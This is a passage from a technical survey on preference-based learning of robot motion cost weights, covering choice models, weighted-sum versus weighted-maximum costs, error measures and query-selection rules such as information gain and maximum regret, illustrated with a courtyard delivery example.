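The two users are indistinguishable only under the error-free and fixed-error models, where an answer shows just which side of the cut the user's weight is on. Under the Boltzmann model, how often the user makes mistakes is also informative. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) concludes that noisy comparisons can identify more about a person's preferences than perfect ones. Perfect answers reveal only the order of the options, while noisy answers, repeated often enough, also reveal the distances between them. At β = 1, the user with w = 0.85 picks A over C 82% of the time, and the user with w = 0.95 does so 92% of the time.

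Repeating that question is more a theoretical possibility than a practical way to learn the weights. The robot would need about 60 repetitions to tell the two users apart nine times out of ten. It would also need to know β, or estimate it from other questions, because a user with w = 0.85 and β = 1.67 would pick A 92% of the time too. And a person who sees the same two motions 60 times will presumably remember their first answer.

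An "about equal" button is more practical. If users press it whenever two costs differ by less than 0.5, the user with w = 0.85 presses it for A and B, whose costs differ by 0.25 at that weight. The user with w = 0.95 still picks A, because the difference is then 0.75. The button therefore gives two cuts instead of one, at w = 0.7 and w = 0.9. As before, this works only if the robot has guessed the 0.5 margin correctly.

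### Trajectories that are useful only as questions

A trajectory that the robot should never drive can still be worth showing. A fifth trajectory, N, with time 3 and jerk 4.5 would be Pareto-optimal, because B is jerkier and C is slower. An even mix of B and C would have time 3 and jerk 3.5, and its cost would be the average of their costs. At least one of B and C therefore has a lower cost than N whatever the weights, so N has no equivalence region and a planner that minimises a weighted sum will never return it.

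N's cost is 4.5 − 1.5w, so comparing it with B, D, A and C adds cuts at 0.333, 0.412, 0.692 and 0.714, for a total of ten cuts and eleven cells. A user who picks N over B must have w below 0.333, which none of the original six questions could have established. All four new cuts fall inside the regions of B and C, so with error-free answers N doesn't help the robot choose a trajectory for this courtyard, but it does help the robot learn the weights, which is useful in later courtyards.

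Even a bad motion can help distinguish between weights. A shaky version of A might have the same travel time of 1 but a jerk of 14. Nobody would choose it over A, which is just as fast and smoother. But its cost equals B's at w = 0.9, so asking the user to compare it with B would distinguish w = 0.85 from w = 0.95, which N can't do.

This complicates the case for filling the candidate set with good motions. Botros and colleagues observe that when roboticists generate candidates from random actions, the results are usually not optimal for any weights, but the robot still learns from them. They favour optimal candidates, partly because uniformly sampled weights and random motions cover the trade-offs badly. Their argument concerns how to compute the set in advance. For narrowing down the user's possible weights, a mediocre trajectory is no worse than a good one, and what matters is the ratio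 between two trajectories' difference in time and their difference in jerk.

### Users who don't add up their costs

The robot can't learn some preferences from any question, because no weights in its model describe them. For example, a user might judge a motion by its worst aspect, multiplying time by 0.55 and jerk by 0.45 and considering only the larger result. That result is 4.05 for A, 2.25 for B, 2.2 for C, 4.4 for D and 2.025 for N, so the user prefers N, which has the lowest.

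No weighted sum can reproduce a preference for N over both B and C, because picking N over B requires w below 0.333 and picking N over C requires w above 0.714. A robot with the error-free model would rule out every weight. The problem is worse if N is missing from the candidate set, because the robot cannot detect it. The user ranks the original four trajectories C, B, A, D, as a weighted-sum user with w between 0.533 and 0.6 would, so all six answers fit the model. The robot then drives C with complete confidence, even in a scene where the robot could have driven N and the user would have liked it better.

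This user's cost function is a weighted maximum, also known as a Chebyshev cost:

c_max(P, w) = max(w₁f₁(P), w₂f₂(P), …, wₙfₙ(P)).

The weighted maximum has the same number of weights as the weighted sum but can reach every Pareto-optimal trajectory. A given trajectory becomes the best one when each weight is inversely proportional to that trajectory's value for the feature. Its weighted features are then all equal, so another trajectory could have a lower maximum only by having a lower value for every feature, which Pareto optimality rules out. For N, this gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

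| Trajectory | Time | Jerk | Best weighted sum for | Best weighted maximum for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 9 | w above 0.8 | w above 0.82 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| N | 3 | 4.5 | never | 0.53 to 0.63 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.53 |
| D | 8 | 1 | w below 0.2 | w below 0.2 |

The maximum depends only on the worst feature, so it can't always distinguish a good motion from a sloppy one. With equal weights, C would tie with an otherwise identical trajectory with a jerk of 3 instead of 2. The usual fix is to add a tiny multiple of the plain sum of the features, which breaks the tie in favour of C.

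Trajectories like N are common in robotics because obstacles create them. A robot can go around a pair of obstacles or squeeze between them, and the trade-off between path length and closeness to obstacles is then often not convex. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, measured how much a weighted sum misses. They drew 200 random settings of the weights, planned the best trajectory for each under a weighted sum and under a weighted maximum, and compared the two sets of trajectories. The first test involved two obstacles, and the second a car on a three-lane road with four features. In the other two, a robot moved through a network of 1,000 points, with closeness to obstacles added up along the path in one test and measured at the nearest point in the other.

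| Problem | Largest gap, sum | Largest gap, maximum | Coverage, sum | Coverage, maximum | Distinct trajectories, sum | Distinct trajectories, maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two obstacles | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 9 | 17 |
| Driving | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 22 | 29 |
| Network, summed closeness | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 11 | 40 |
| Network, nearest point | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 6 | 10 |

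The gap is the largest distance from any Pareto-optimal trade-off to the nearest trajectory found, so lower is better. Coverage is the share of the space of feature values that the collection equals or beats. The weighted maximum performed best on every measure in every problem, though it barely improved coverage in the driving test. The simulations involved no users, so it is unknown how often somebody would want one of the extra trajectories.

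Finding the best path through a network is easy with a weighted sum, but Wilde and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard with a weighted maximum, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Their algorithm has to store many partial paths to each point. When they capped these at 50 per point, it found almost optimal paths on a network of 2,000 points in under three seconds, about 250 times as long as an ordinary planner needs.

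*Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much faster method for weighted-maximum planning. The method repeatedly cuts a stretch out of the path and replans it with an ordinary weighted sum, which often works because a short stretch can have a convex trade-off even when the whole path does not. For a robot arm in a kitchen, planning took 2.7 seconds on average instead of 1,048, and the objective value was about 1% above the optimum. In a test with two features, the weighted sum found 15 distinct Pareto-optimal paths, the exact weighted-maximum planner found 69 and the fast one found 52. Slow planning matters less when the robot computes its candidates before the user arrives, although it still has to plan a motion for each new delivery afterwards.

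They also limit how much a robot can lose by planning with the wrong formula. For n non-negative terms, the maximum is at most the sum, and the sum is at most n times the maximum. So if a weighted-sum planner has the user's weights, the weighted maximum of its trajectory is at most n times that of the best trajectory. For the user above, it could in principle be twice as high. With w = 0.55, the planner picks C, which has a weighted maximum of 2.2 instead of 2.025, or 9% more. The bound assumes that the robot has the right weights, which a learner using the wrong formula may not find.

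Learning these weights from choices is less developed than planning with them, and Wilde and colleagues left it to future work. Many of the methods described so far depend on the cost being linear in the weights. With a maximum, the weights that favour P over Q no longer form a half-space, and with three or more features they may not form a convex set. The shortcut of planning for the average weight also fails, because a trajectory's expected cost is no longer its cost at the average weight. Learning with a maximum is still possible, since *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) presents a method outside robotics that learns from a person's choices with a Chebyshev function as their utility.

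Claims to cover all trade-offs need checking against the form of the cost function. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) says it proves that preferences can yield policies across the entire Pareto front. But its objective is a weighted sum, and its algorithm is for the convex front, which would leave out N.

A user may also have no fixed exchange rate between time and jerk. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people answer that two trajectories are incomparable rather than equally good. If the user finds A and D about equal, w is close to 0.53, but if the user finds them incomparable because one is too jerky and the other too slow, there is no w to estimate.

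In the strict version of Drago and colleagues' model, users state a preference only when one trajectory is at least as good as the other on every feature. None of the courtyard trajectories dominates another, so such a user would answer "incomparable" to all six questions. Drago and colleagues also prove that with two or more objectives, no choice model that treats incomparability sensibly gives a convex fitting problem. A learner may therefore settle on an estimate that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

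### Features that never vary, or were never measured

A feature that is the same for every candidate cancels out of every question, as the goal did in the rug example. Suppose the designer adds closeness to people as a third feature, but the courtyard is empty, so every trajectory scores zero on it. A user with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on time, jerk and closeness then ranks the trajectories the same way as a user with 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. In the triangle of weights, every cut is a line through the corner where closeness has all the weight, so the robot learns only the ratio of the time weight to the jerk weight. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the first user picks C over B 62% of the time and the second 51%, so the robot could easily mistake someone who cares a lot about safety for someone clicking at random.

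Features that vary together are just as bad. If each trajectory's closeness to people equaled its jerk, weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) would give identical costs for every candidate, so users with those weights would have no reason to answer differently, even with a slider or an "about equal" button. The robot could tell these users apart only in a scene where it could go smoothly through a crowd or jerkily around it.

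A user can look unreliable because the designer left out a feature. For example, a warehouse operator's preferences may change with the day of the week, which the features don't include. Wilde and colleagues rely on the error probability p to account for the resulting contradictions.

Sometimes no contradictions appear. Suppose C runs past a flower bed that the user with w = 0.5 wants the robot to avoid, which adds 1 to C's cost for them. They now rank the trajectories B, C, D, A from best to worst. When the robot searches as before, they pick B over C and then C over A, so it concludes that w is between 0.6 and 0.7. It drives B, which is what they want here, but it takes the wrong weight to the next courtyard, where there may be no flowers. Only asking the user to compare A and D would expose the mistake, because they prefer D, which the robot's model rules out for any w above 0.533. The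 robot doesn't ask because its model already treats the answer as certain.

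## Should learning be judged by the weights or by the robot's behaviour?

In the courtyard with the flower bed, the robot drove the trajectory the user wanted but had learned the wrong weights. This counts as successful learning if researchers compare trajectories, but not if they compare weights. In a simulation, they invent the user, so they know the true weights and can make either comparison.

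In their 2020 paper on maximum regret, Wilde and colleagues use one measure for each. Let w be the full list of learned weights, P the best trajectory for them, w* the user's true weights and P* the best trajectory for those. Then

weight error = ½ [1 − (w · w*) / (‖w‖ ‖w*‖)]

path error = c(P, w*) / c(P*, w*) − 1.

The fraction in the first formula is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, which many papers report as "alignment". The weight error is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions, though it can't exceed 0.5 when the weights are non-negative. A path error of 0.1 means that the robot's trajectory has a 10% higher cost for the user than the best one.

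| True weight on time | Learned weight on time | Robot drives | Weight error | Path error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | C, correctly | 0.077 | 0 |
| 0.21 | 0.19 | D instead of C | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | C, correctly | 0.036 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | B instead of C | 0.036 | 0.17 |

The weight error in the first row is more than 350 times the one in the second, yet only the second robot drives the wrong trajectory. That mistake raises the user's cost by only about 2%, from 2.42 for C to 2.47 for D at w = 0.21. In the last two rows the weight errors are equal, but one robot drives the right trajectory and the other drives one that adds 17% to the user's cost.

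Weight error also depends on the units. If the designer measures jerk in units ten times as large, the jerk values shrink by a factor of ten and the jerk weights grow by the same factor, so the robot's choices stay the same. But the weight errors in the last two rows change from 0.036 each to 0.0008 and 0.004. Path error depends instead on costs that all the trajectories share. Suppose every trajectory also includes a lift ride that takes 10 units of time. For the user with w = 0.5, the cost of B is still 0.5 higher than the cost of C, but the path error falls from 17% to 6% because the total cost is higher.

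### Predicting how the robot will do in a new scene

For the user with w = 0.5, the path error can take only four values: 0 if the robot drives C, 0.17 for B, 0.5 for D and 0.67 for A. If the robot guessed weights at random, its weight errors would spread over a continuous range, but its path errors would take only those four values. Wilde and colleagues found a similar pattern in a driving simulator, even though the car's controls were continuous. For 3,000 random sets of weights, the weight error was spread evenly and the path error clustered at a few values.

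They then tested which error better predicts the robot's behaviour in scenes it has not trained on. They drew 40 random users, generated 200 estimates of each user's weights, and computed both errors in one training scene. They created five test scenes by changing the other car's starting state. The path error in training had a correlation of 0.92 with the path error in testing, compared with 0.28 for the weight error. In a version with more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. Weight errors below 0.01 reliably led to the best trajectory in every test scene, but learners rarely get that close in a few questions.

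The gap probably arose because the driving scenes were so similar. Speed, heading, lane position and distance to the other car matter in all of them, so a weight that barely affects the car's behaviour in training probably barely affects it in testing. A mistake in such a weight increases the weight error but hardly changes the path error.

In a third task, neither weight error nor path error predicted anything. A mobile robot moved through a building with 18 areas that the user had marked as desirable or undesirable for robot traffic. The 19 features were travel time and the length of path in each area, and the scenes differed in start and goal. A robot can have zero path error on one route even if its weights are arbitrary for areas far from that route, and the next route may go through those areas. Weight error does no better, presumably because it combines all 19 weights when any one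 route depends on only a few. The choice of measure can still affect how methods compare. On this robot, two rules for choosing questions had equally poor weight errors but very different path errors.

### When both measures mislead

The 2020 results make path error look like the better measure, provided the features matter everywhere. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, are more pessimistic about both measures. Their first example is a robot that drives at constant speed along Dubins paths, which are made of straight lines and circular arcs. The features are path length and squared jerk, and the user weights them equally. Two estimates of these weights are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions.

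| Learned weights (length, jerk) | Alignment | Extra cost, first goal | Extra cost, second goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

The lowest possible costs are 5.84 for the first goal and 3.39 for the second. Alignment doesn't distinguish the two estimates. Regret does, but the first estimate has lower regret for one goal and the second for the other, so a researcher who tested only one goal could pick the wrong estimate for the next.

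They also prove two worst-case results. The first is that an alignment arbitrarily close to 1 puts no limit on regret. A short calculation shows why. Since P is the cheapest trajectory under the learned weights, w · (f(P) − f(P*)) is at most zero, and therefore

regret = w* · (f(P) − f(P*)) ≤ (w* − w) · (f(P) − f(P*)).

The right-hand side is small if the weights are nearly correct, but it grows with the difference between the trajectories. Multiplying every time and jerk in the courtyard by 1,000 moves none of the boundaries but raises the regret in the second row of the first table from 0.05 to 50. Second, good behaviour in a training scene does not guarantee good behaviour in a test scene. In the extreme case of a courtyard with only one sensible path, every estimate of the weights scores perfectly.

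Worst cases may be rare, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also ran simulations of three tasks. For each task they drew 100 random sets of weights, used some as the true weights of simulated users, and treated all 100 as estimates of each user's weights. They measured behaviour by relative reward, which is the reward of the learned trajectory divided by that of the best one. It gives much the same information as path error. The table gives the average correlation, with the average rank correlation in brackets. Rank correlation depends only on the order in which each measure puts the estimates.

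| Task | Features | Alignment with relative reward | Relative reward in training with relative reward in testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation near people | 3 | 0.41 (0.50) | 0.44 (0.45) |
| Driving | 4 | 0.45 (0.56) | 0.48 (0.76) |
| Arm serving drinks | 8 | 0.45 (0.42) | 0.80 (0.80) |

For the arm, behaviour in training was clearly a better guide than alignment. For navigation, both were about equally weak. In the driving task, behaviour in training predicted the order of the estimates fairly well but not the size of their errors. Results also varied widely around the averages. Even for the arm, the correlation between training and testing ranged from −0.21 to 1.00 depending on the user and the scene. For one navigation user, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 led to less than a quarter of the achievable reward, normalised within each scene.

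The driving correlation of 0.48 is far below the 0.92 from 2020, although both experiments used the same simulator. Several differences could explain the gap. The 2020 paper gives a single correlation across all users, which can be high just because some users are easy to satisfy in every scene, while the later paper averages separate correlations. The later experiment also included driving scenes where almost any weights were close to optimal for most users, which left little variation to predict. It also used only non-negative weights, whereas the earlier experiment allowed users who wanted to leave the road. The 0.92 is therefore weak evidence that path error transfers well in general.

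Neither experiment gives much evidence about how the measures behave late in successful learning. Wilde and Alonso-Mora's estimates were random guesses, and a learner that has asked good questions should have estimates much closer to the truth. They also acknowledge that their planning problems were fairly simple.

### What accurate weights guarantee

If a robot only has to repeat one delivery, a low path error on that delivery is enough. The weights matter more if the robot will work in other courtyards. Mistaking w = 0.85 for w = 0.95 causes no path error in the first courtyard, but a path error of 17% in the one with trajectories E and F.

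Accurate weights limit such losses in every scene, if accuracy means the right ratios. Suppose that all features are non-negative and all weights, true and learned, are above zero. For each feature, divide the true weight by the learned one, and call the largest result M and the smallest m. Then

c(P, w*) ≤ M c(P, w) ≤ M c(P*, w) ≤ (M/m) c(P*, w*).

The first and last steps follow from the definitions of M and m, and the middle step holds because P is the optimal trajectory under the learned weights. The path error therefore cannot exceed M/m − 1 in any scene. This limit is 13% for a true weight of 0.21 and a learned weight of 0.19. It is 267% for a true weight of 0.25 and a learned weight of 0.55, a difference that looked harmless in the first courtyard.

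The cosine gives no such guarantee, because it barely changes when a small weight is wrong. Suppose the user's weights on time, jerk and closeness to people are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the robot learns 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The weight error is about 0.00005. But closeness has no upper limit if the designer defines it as one divided by distance. The robot, which gives closeness no weight, would still drive a trajectory that saves a moment by nearly brushing against someone. That trajectory could have a closeness of 1,000, which would add 10 to this user's cost, more than three times the whole cost of C.

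Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest testing behaviour in several scenes, perhaps chosen to be as difficult as possible for the learned weights. They also suggest adjusting the weights after learning. Many weights do equally well in training, so the robot can choose those with the best worst case in other scenes. Suppose the robot has learned in the first courtyard only that w is between 0.8 and 1. In the second courtyard, it drives E if the weight is above 0.9, with a path error of at most 33%, and F if the weight is below 0.9, with a path error that could reach 50%. Adjusting the weights only helps if the robot has some idea of which scenes to expect.

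### Measures in current use

Recent papers have not settled on one measure. Tung and colleagues, who want the robot to learn weights that work in many environments, report the correlation between true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. If the grid contains every combination of values, this correlation equals the cosine after each weight is multiplied by how much its feature varies across the grid, so it doesn't depend on the features' units. But the grid includes combinations that no trajectory could have, such as a time of 1 with a jerk of 1, and the correlation still doesn't reflect which trajectory comes out best. Over an evenly spaced grid covering the courtyard's range of times and jerks, the estimates 0.3 and 0.7 score 0.94 and 0.92 for the user with w = 0.5, although one leads to the right trajectory and the other to a path error of 17%.

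Merker and colleagues measure behaviour instead. They take the 20 trajectories that the learned weights rank highest in a held-out test set, then divide the average of their true rewards by the range of true rewards in the set. This tests the weights on trajectories the robot has not asked the user about. However, the set mixes many starts and goals, so a robot can score well by identifying 20 good trajectories even if it can't find the best one for each delivery.

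Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, report both alignment and regret. They compared three ways of choosing questions in an abstract task with 4, 8, 16 or 32 features and in four simulated applications, which included driving and designing a robot's face. Alignment and regret ranked the three methods in the same order every time, so either measure would have been enough to compare them in these tests. The paper also reports the average true reward of the trajectories shown to the user. The method that chose questions by information gain had the best alignment and regret in all four applications, but the trajectories it showed had an average reward close to zero, so a user would have watched mediocre motions throughout the training even as the robot's estimate improved.

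Other measures compare the preferences that two sets of weights imply. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes checking how well a reward function reproduces a person's preferences over distributions of trajectories. A simple version for the courtyard would count correctly ordered pairs. For the user with w = 0.5, the estimate 0.3 orders five of the six pairs correctly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions without training a robot on either, and showed that a low distance predicts low regret. Ellis and colleagues recommend computing preference-based measures on trajectories from the place where the robot will work, even if the user answers questions about a simulation.

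With real people, nobody knows the true weights, so researchers can't compute weight error or path error. Instead, they can set aside some of the user's answers and check how well the learned weights predict them. The usual score is the log-likelihood of those answers. In their work on slider feedback, Wilde and colleagues point out that this score doesn't directly measure the robot's performance and is better suited to comparing methods. The best achievable score also depends on how consistent the user is, because even the true weights can't predict the user's mistakes.

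The user studies by Tung and colleagues and by Merker and colleagues avoid this problem by telling participants what to want. Tung and colleagues asked 25 people to keep the robot away from electronics in one task and off asphalt roads in another, then compared the learned rewards with weights the researchers had chosen. Merker and colleagues gave 12 people four objectives and showed them three trajectories that were good under the chosen weights. The participants never saw the weights. If someone cared more about avoiding the electronics than the researchers had intended, a robot that learned this correctly would have got a lower score.

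## Which trajectories should the robot show next?

Most robots of this kind choose their questions greedily. Each time, they show the pair of trajectories that scores highest under the current belief, without planning later questions. Bıyık and colleagues use this approach because finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard in general.

The methods differ in the score they use. Volume removal and information gain measure how much an answer is expected to reveal about the weights. The other two methods, which Wilde, Kulić and Smith developed, measure progress towards the right trajectory.

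### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose questions for a simulated autonomous car by volume removal. To apply Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies its belief in each set of weights by the probability of the user's answer under those weights. Before rescaling, these products add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the volume removed.

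Let q be the probability that the user picks P over Q, averaged over the belief. If the user picks P, the total falls from 1 to q, so the robot removes 1 − q. If the user picks Q, it removes q. The expected volume removed is therefore

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

which is largest when q is one half. If users never make mistakes, the best question is the one that comes closest to cutting the belief in half. The courtyard robot, starting from a uniform belief, would show A and D, because their cut at 0.533 is nearest the middle.

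Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of questions their method needs. In simulated driving, the method learned faster than methods that did not actively choose their questions.

This rule can fail when users make mistakes. If the robot shows C twice, the user picks each copy with probability one half, whatever their weights. The score is then at its maximum because q is one half, but the robot learns nothing. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical trajectories is always a best solution under this rule. The table shows the scores for the courtyard, using the five equally likely weights from before (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) and the Boltzmann choice model with β = 1.

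| Query | Chance of picking the first | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, D | 0.47 | 0.498 | 0.679 |
| B, D | 0.60 | 0.481 | 0.514 |
| A, C | 0.30 | 0.423 | 0.444 |
| B, C | 0.42 | 0.486 | 0.245 |
| A, B | 0.26 | 0.382 | 0.188 |
| C, D | 0.74 | 0.382 | 0.188 |
| C, C | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |

Volume removal also ranks B against C above B against D, although the second question would give twice as much information. The rule doesn't distinguish between two reasons the robot may be unsure of the answer. The robot may not know what the user wants, in which case the answer would help, or the user may find the two motions equally good, in which case the answer is nearly random.

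Volume removal nevertheless worked well in earlier studies. According to Bıyık and colleagues, this is because an optimiser searching all possible trajectories usually gets stuck on another, often more informative pair before it finds two identical ones. A robot with a stored candidate set scores every pair, so it will find any identical ones. Deleting exact duplicates is not enough, since two nearly identical motions score almost as well. Adding an "about equal" button helps more, because a pair of identical trajectories then no longer scores highest.

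### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed scoring questions by information gain instead. This is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief, and it can also be written in terms of the answer:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w).

H is the entropy in bits. It is 1 for an even chance between two answers and 0 for a certain answer. The two versions are equal because the answer carries as much information about the weights as the weights carry about the answer. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the user's answer, and the robot subtracts the second term, the user's own uncertainty.

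For A against D, the robot's uncertainty is 0.997 bits and the user's averages 0.318, so the gain is 0.679 bits. For B against C, the robot's uncertainty is almost as high, at 0.979, but the user's averages 0.734 because several of the five users would find the choice hard. For two copies of C, both uncertainties are 1 and the gain is zero. So the robot prefers questions that the user can answer easily but whose answers it can't predict.

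To compute the score, the robot draws M sets of weights from its belief and evaluates

(1/M) Σ_answers Σ_w P(answer | w) log₂ [M · P(answer | w) / Σ_w′ P(answer | w′)].

The number of operations is of the same order as for volume removal. The table above is this formula with M = 5.

Bıyık and colleagues also proved that, if the candidate set is finite and sampling errors are negligible, greedily chosen questions are at least 63% as informative as the best sequence of the same length. Three times as many greedy questions would be at least 95% as informative as that sequence. The proof relies on diminishing returns, since on average a question doesn't become more informative once the robot has the answers to others. The guarantee applies only to information about the weights, so it doesn't cover how well the robot will drive.

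Diminishing returns also give a rule for when to stop asking questions. A designer can assign each question a penalty in bits, for the user's time or for a pair of trajectories that is hard to interpret, and subtract it from the expected information gain. If the result is negative even for the best question, the robot should stop, because no series of later questions can be expected to make up the loss. It is hard to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth.

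In simulations of four tasks with 100 random users, information gain aligned the learned weights with the true ones faster than volume removal did. It also led to fewer wrong answers, although its questions were only slightly easier than random ones. In a user study, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks, and 12 people answered questions about a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in shuffled order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the trajectories learned from those questions.

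Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the human uncertainty in the second term comes from the choice model. If the model is wrong about which questions a person finds hard, the robot will be too.

### Rejecting whole regions

A robot that maximises information gain may use questions to resolve distinctions that don't affect its driving, such as exactly where w lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

*Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning through Interaction* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2018) had already introduced equivalence regions. Its method assumed error-free answers, and the robot stopped asking questions when one region contained all the weights still possible. Because the regions are convex, the robot only has to check the corners of the set of possible weights. In the courtyard, these are the two ends of the range.

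In 2019, Wilde and colleagues turned the regions into a rule for choosing questions when users make mistakes. The robot has a belief bᵢ in each region i. As before, the likelihood Lᵢ of an answer is p, 1 − p or one half, depending on where the region lies relative to the cut. Before rescaling, the belief after the answer sums to Σ bᵢLᵢ. The robot picks the question for which it expects the largest drop,

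1 − Σ bᵢLᵢ.

This is volume removal applied to regions instead of individual weights, so a region's width doesn't affect how much it counts. Suppose all four courtyard regions start at 25% and p = 0.85. The robot first asks the user to compare B and C, because that comparison puts two regions on each side of the cut. If the user answers without error, one more question identifies the region that contains their weights. The robot compares A with B if the user picked B, or C with D if they picked C.

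The rule still has a mild form of volume removal's flaw. A region that the cut runs through gets a factor of one half for either answer, which the score counts as ideal uncertainty. A question can therefore get the top score by separating just two regions and cutting through all the others, although the robot learns nothing about the regions that are cut. The rule also doesn't account for how different the trajectories are. If the candidate set contained ten slight variations on C, each best for its own small range of weights, the robot would use questions to tell them apart.

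Wilde and colleagues tested the rule in simulations of a real industrial site. Users had marked one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid. These gave 26 to 52 constraints, each with an unknown weight. To make the comparison fair, the volume-removal robot chose from the same stored paths. Both robots kept the best path so far as one of the two options, so that a user could let the robot work and give feedback when convenient.

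After 30 questions, the robot that rejected regions was more than 50% sure of the right path in 70% of trials, compared with 40% for volume removal. The simulated users followed the choice model that volume removal assumes, so they did not favour region rejection. When users answered one in five questions wrongly on average, regardless of the paths shown, the figures fell to 42% and 20%. An error of 0.1 in the robot's estimate of p made little difference.

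Wilde and colleagues attribute the gap to how enormously the regions vary in size. Volume removal often cuts away a large volume of weights without much changing the belief in any region. However, a robot can't normally list all the regions, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. It has to find some by sampling weights and will probably miss small ones.

### Maximum regret

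In 2020, Wilde and colleagues proposed a rule that considers how bad a mistake would be. The robot looks for two trajectories that could each be the right one, given the answers so far, and for which choosing the wrong one would be much worse than choosing the right one.

1. Draw a sample of weights evenly from the allowed range and plan the best trajectory for each.
2. Take every two sampled weights, w_P with best trajectory P and w_Q with best trajectory Q. Compute the relative regret of driving P when w_Q is true, c(P, w_Q) / c(Q, w_Q), and of driving Q when w_P is true, c(Q, w_P) / c(P, w_P).
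3. Add the two ratios, then multiply the sum by the current belief in w_P and by the current belief in w_Q.
4. Show the user the pair of trajectories with the highest result.
5. Multiply the belief in each sampled weight by p if it agrees with the user's answer and by 1 − p if it doesn't, then rescale and return to step 3.
6. After the last question, average the weights under the final belief and return the best trajectory for that average.

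The robot can do the first two steps before the user arrives. The ratios never change, so between questions the robot only has to multiply them by new beliefs. Without sampling, finding the pair with the highest regret is a hard non-convex problem.

The rule adds the regrets in both directions because a mistake can be minor in one direction and serious in the other. It multiplies by the beliefs so that the robot doesn't give too much weight to serious mistakes that the user's earlier answers have made unlikely. The rule is therefore a compromise between planning for the worst case and planning for the likely one.

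Anyone who implements the formula with costs should subtract one from each ratio, because otherwise the ratios for two weights with the same best trajectory add up to 2 instead of 0. With the five courtyard weights and p = 0.85, a user with w = 0.5 who answers truthfully picks D over A and then C over D. The robot then has a belief of about 0.40 in each of the two weights for which C is best and 0.07 in each of the others. Without the subtraction, showing C twice scores 0.40 × 0.40 × 2, or about 0.31, while the best pair of different trajectories scores 0.13. With the subtraction, showing C twice scores zero and the robot asks about A and C. Wilde and colleagues avoided the problem in their driving experiments by using rewards and defining regret as one minus the ratio.

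### Where information and regret disagree

The two approaches can lead to different questions even with four trajectories, although the first question may be the same. If users make no mistakes and the courtyard robot's belief is uniform, both information gain and maximum regret lead it to ask about A and D first. This pair has the highest information gain because its cut is closest to the middle. It has the highest maximum-regret score because of the costs at the extremes. For a user who cares only about jerk, A has nine times the cost of D, and for one who cares only about time, D has eight times the cost of A. These ratios add up to 17, more than twice the score of any other pair.

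If the user picks A, w is between 0.533 and 1, and the answers to three questions are still uncertain. The last two columns show the regret that could remain after the answer if the robot then drives the best trajectory for the average weight.

| Next query | Information gain (bits) | Summed relative regret | Worst regret left | Expected regret left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | 0.985 | 3.31 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
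| A, C | 0.940 | 5.54 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| B, C | 0.592 | 2.49 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

A robot using information gain asks about A and B. If the user picks A, then A is the right trajectory for them. If they pick B, the robot drives B. The worst case is then a user with w just above 0.533, for whom C's cost would have been about 0.33 lower.

A robot using maximum regret asks the user to choose between A and C. If the user picks A, then w is between 0.7 and 1. The robot then drives A, but a user with w = 0.7 would have preferred B, which has a cost of 2.9 instead of 3.4. The remaining maximum regret is therefore 0.5, which is larger than what remains when the robot uses information gain.

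This happens because the score measures the regret from confusing two trajectories before the user answers, not the regret that remains afterward. The pair A and C scores highly because C has four times the cost of A for a user with w = 1. But the robot was not going to drive C for that user, since its average weight is 0.767 and it would drive B. Maximum regret is a greedy heuristic, and it can lead the robot to guard against a mistake it was unlikely to make.

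The advantage reverses at the next question. Suppose the robot using information gain has learned that the user prefers B to A, so w is between 0.533 and 0.8. Only B and C can still be best, but the robot asks about A and C, because their cut at 0.7 gives 0.954 bits and the cut between B and C gives only 0.811. If the user picks C, the robot still can't tell whether B or C is best and needs a fourth question. With maximum regret, the robot shows only trajectories that are best for some weight it still considers possible, so it always finds the best one within three questions. The averages are close, at 2.43 questions for information gain and 2.47 for maximum regret. Rejecting regions always takes two questions, partly because the four regions split so neatly.

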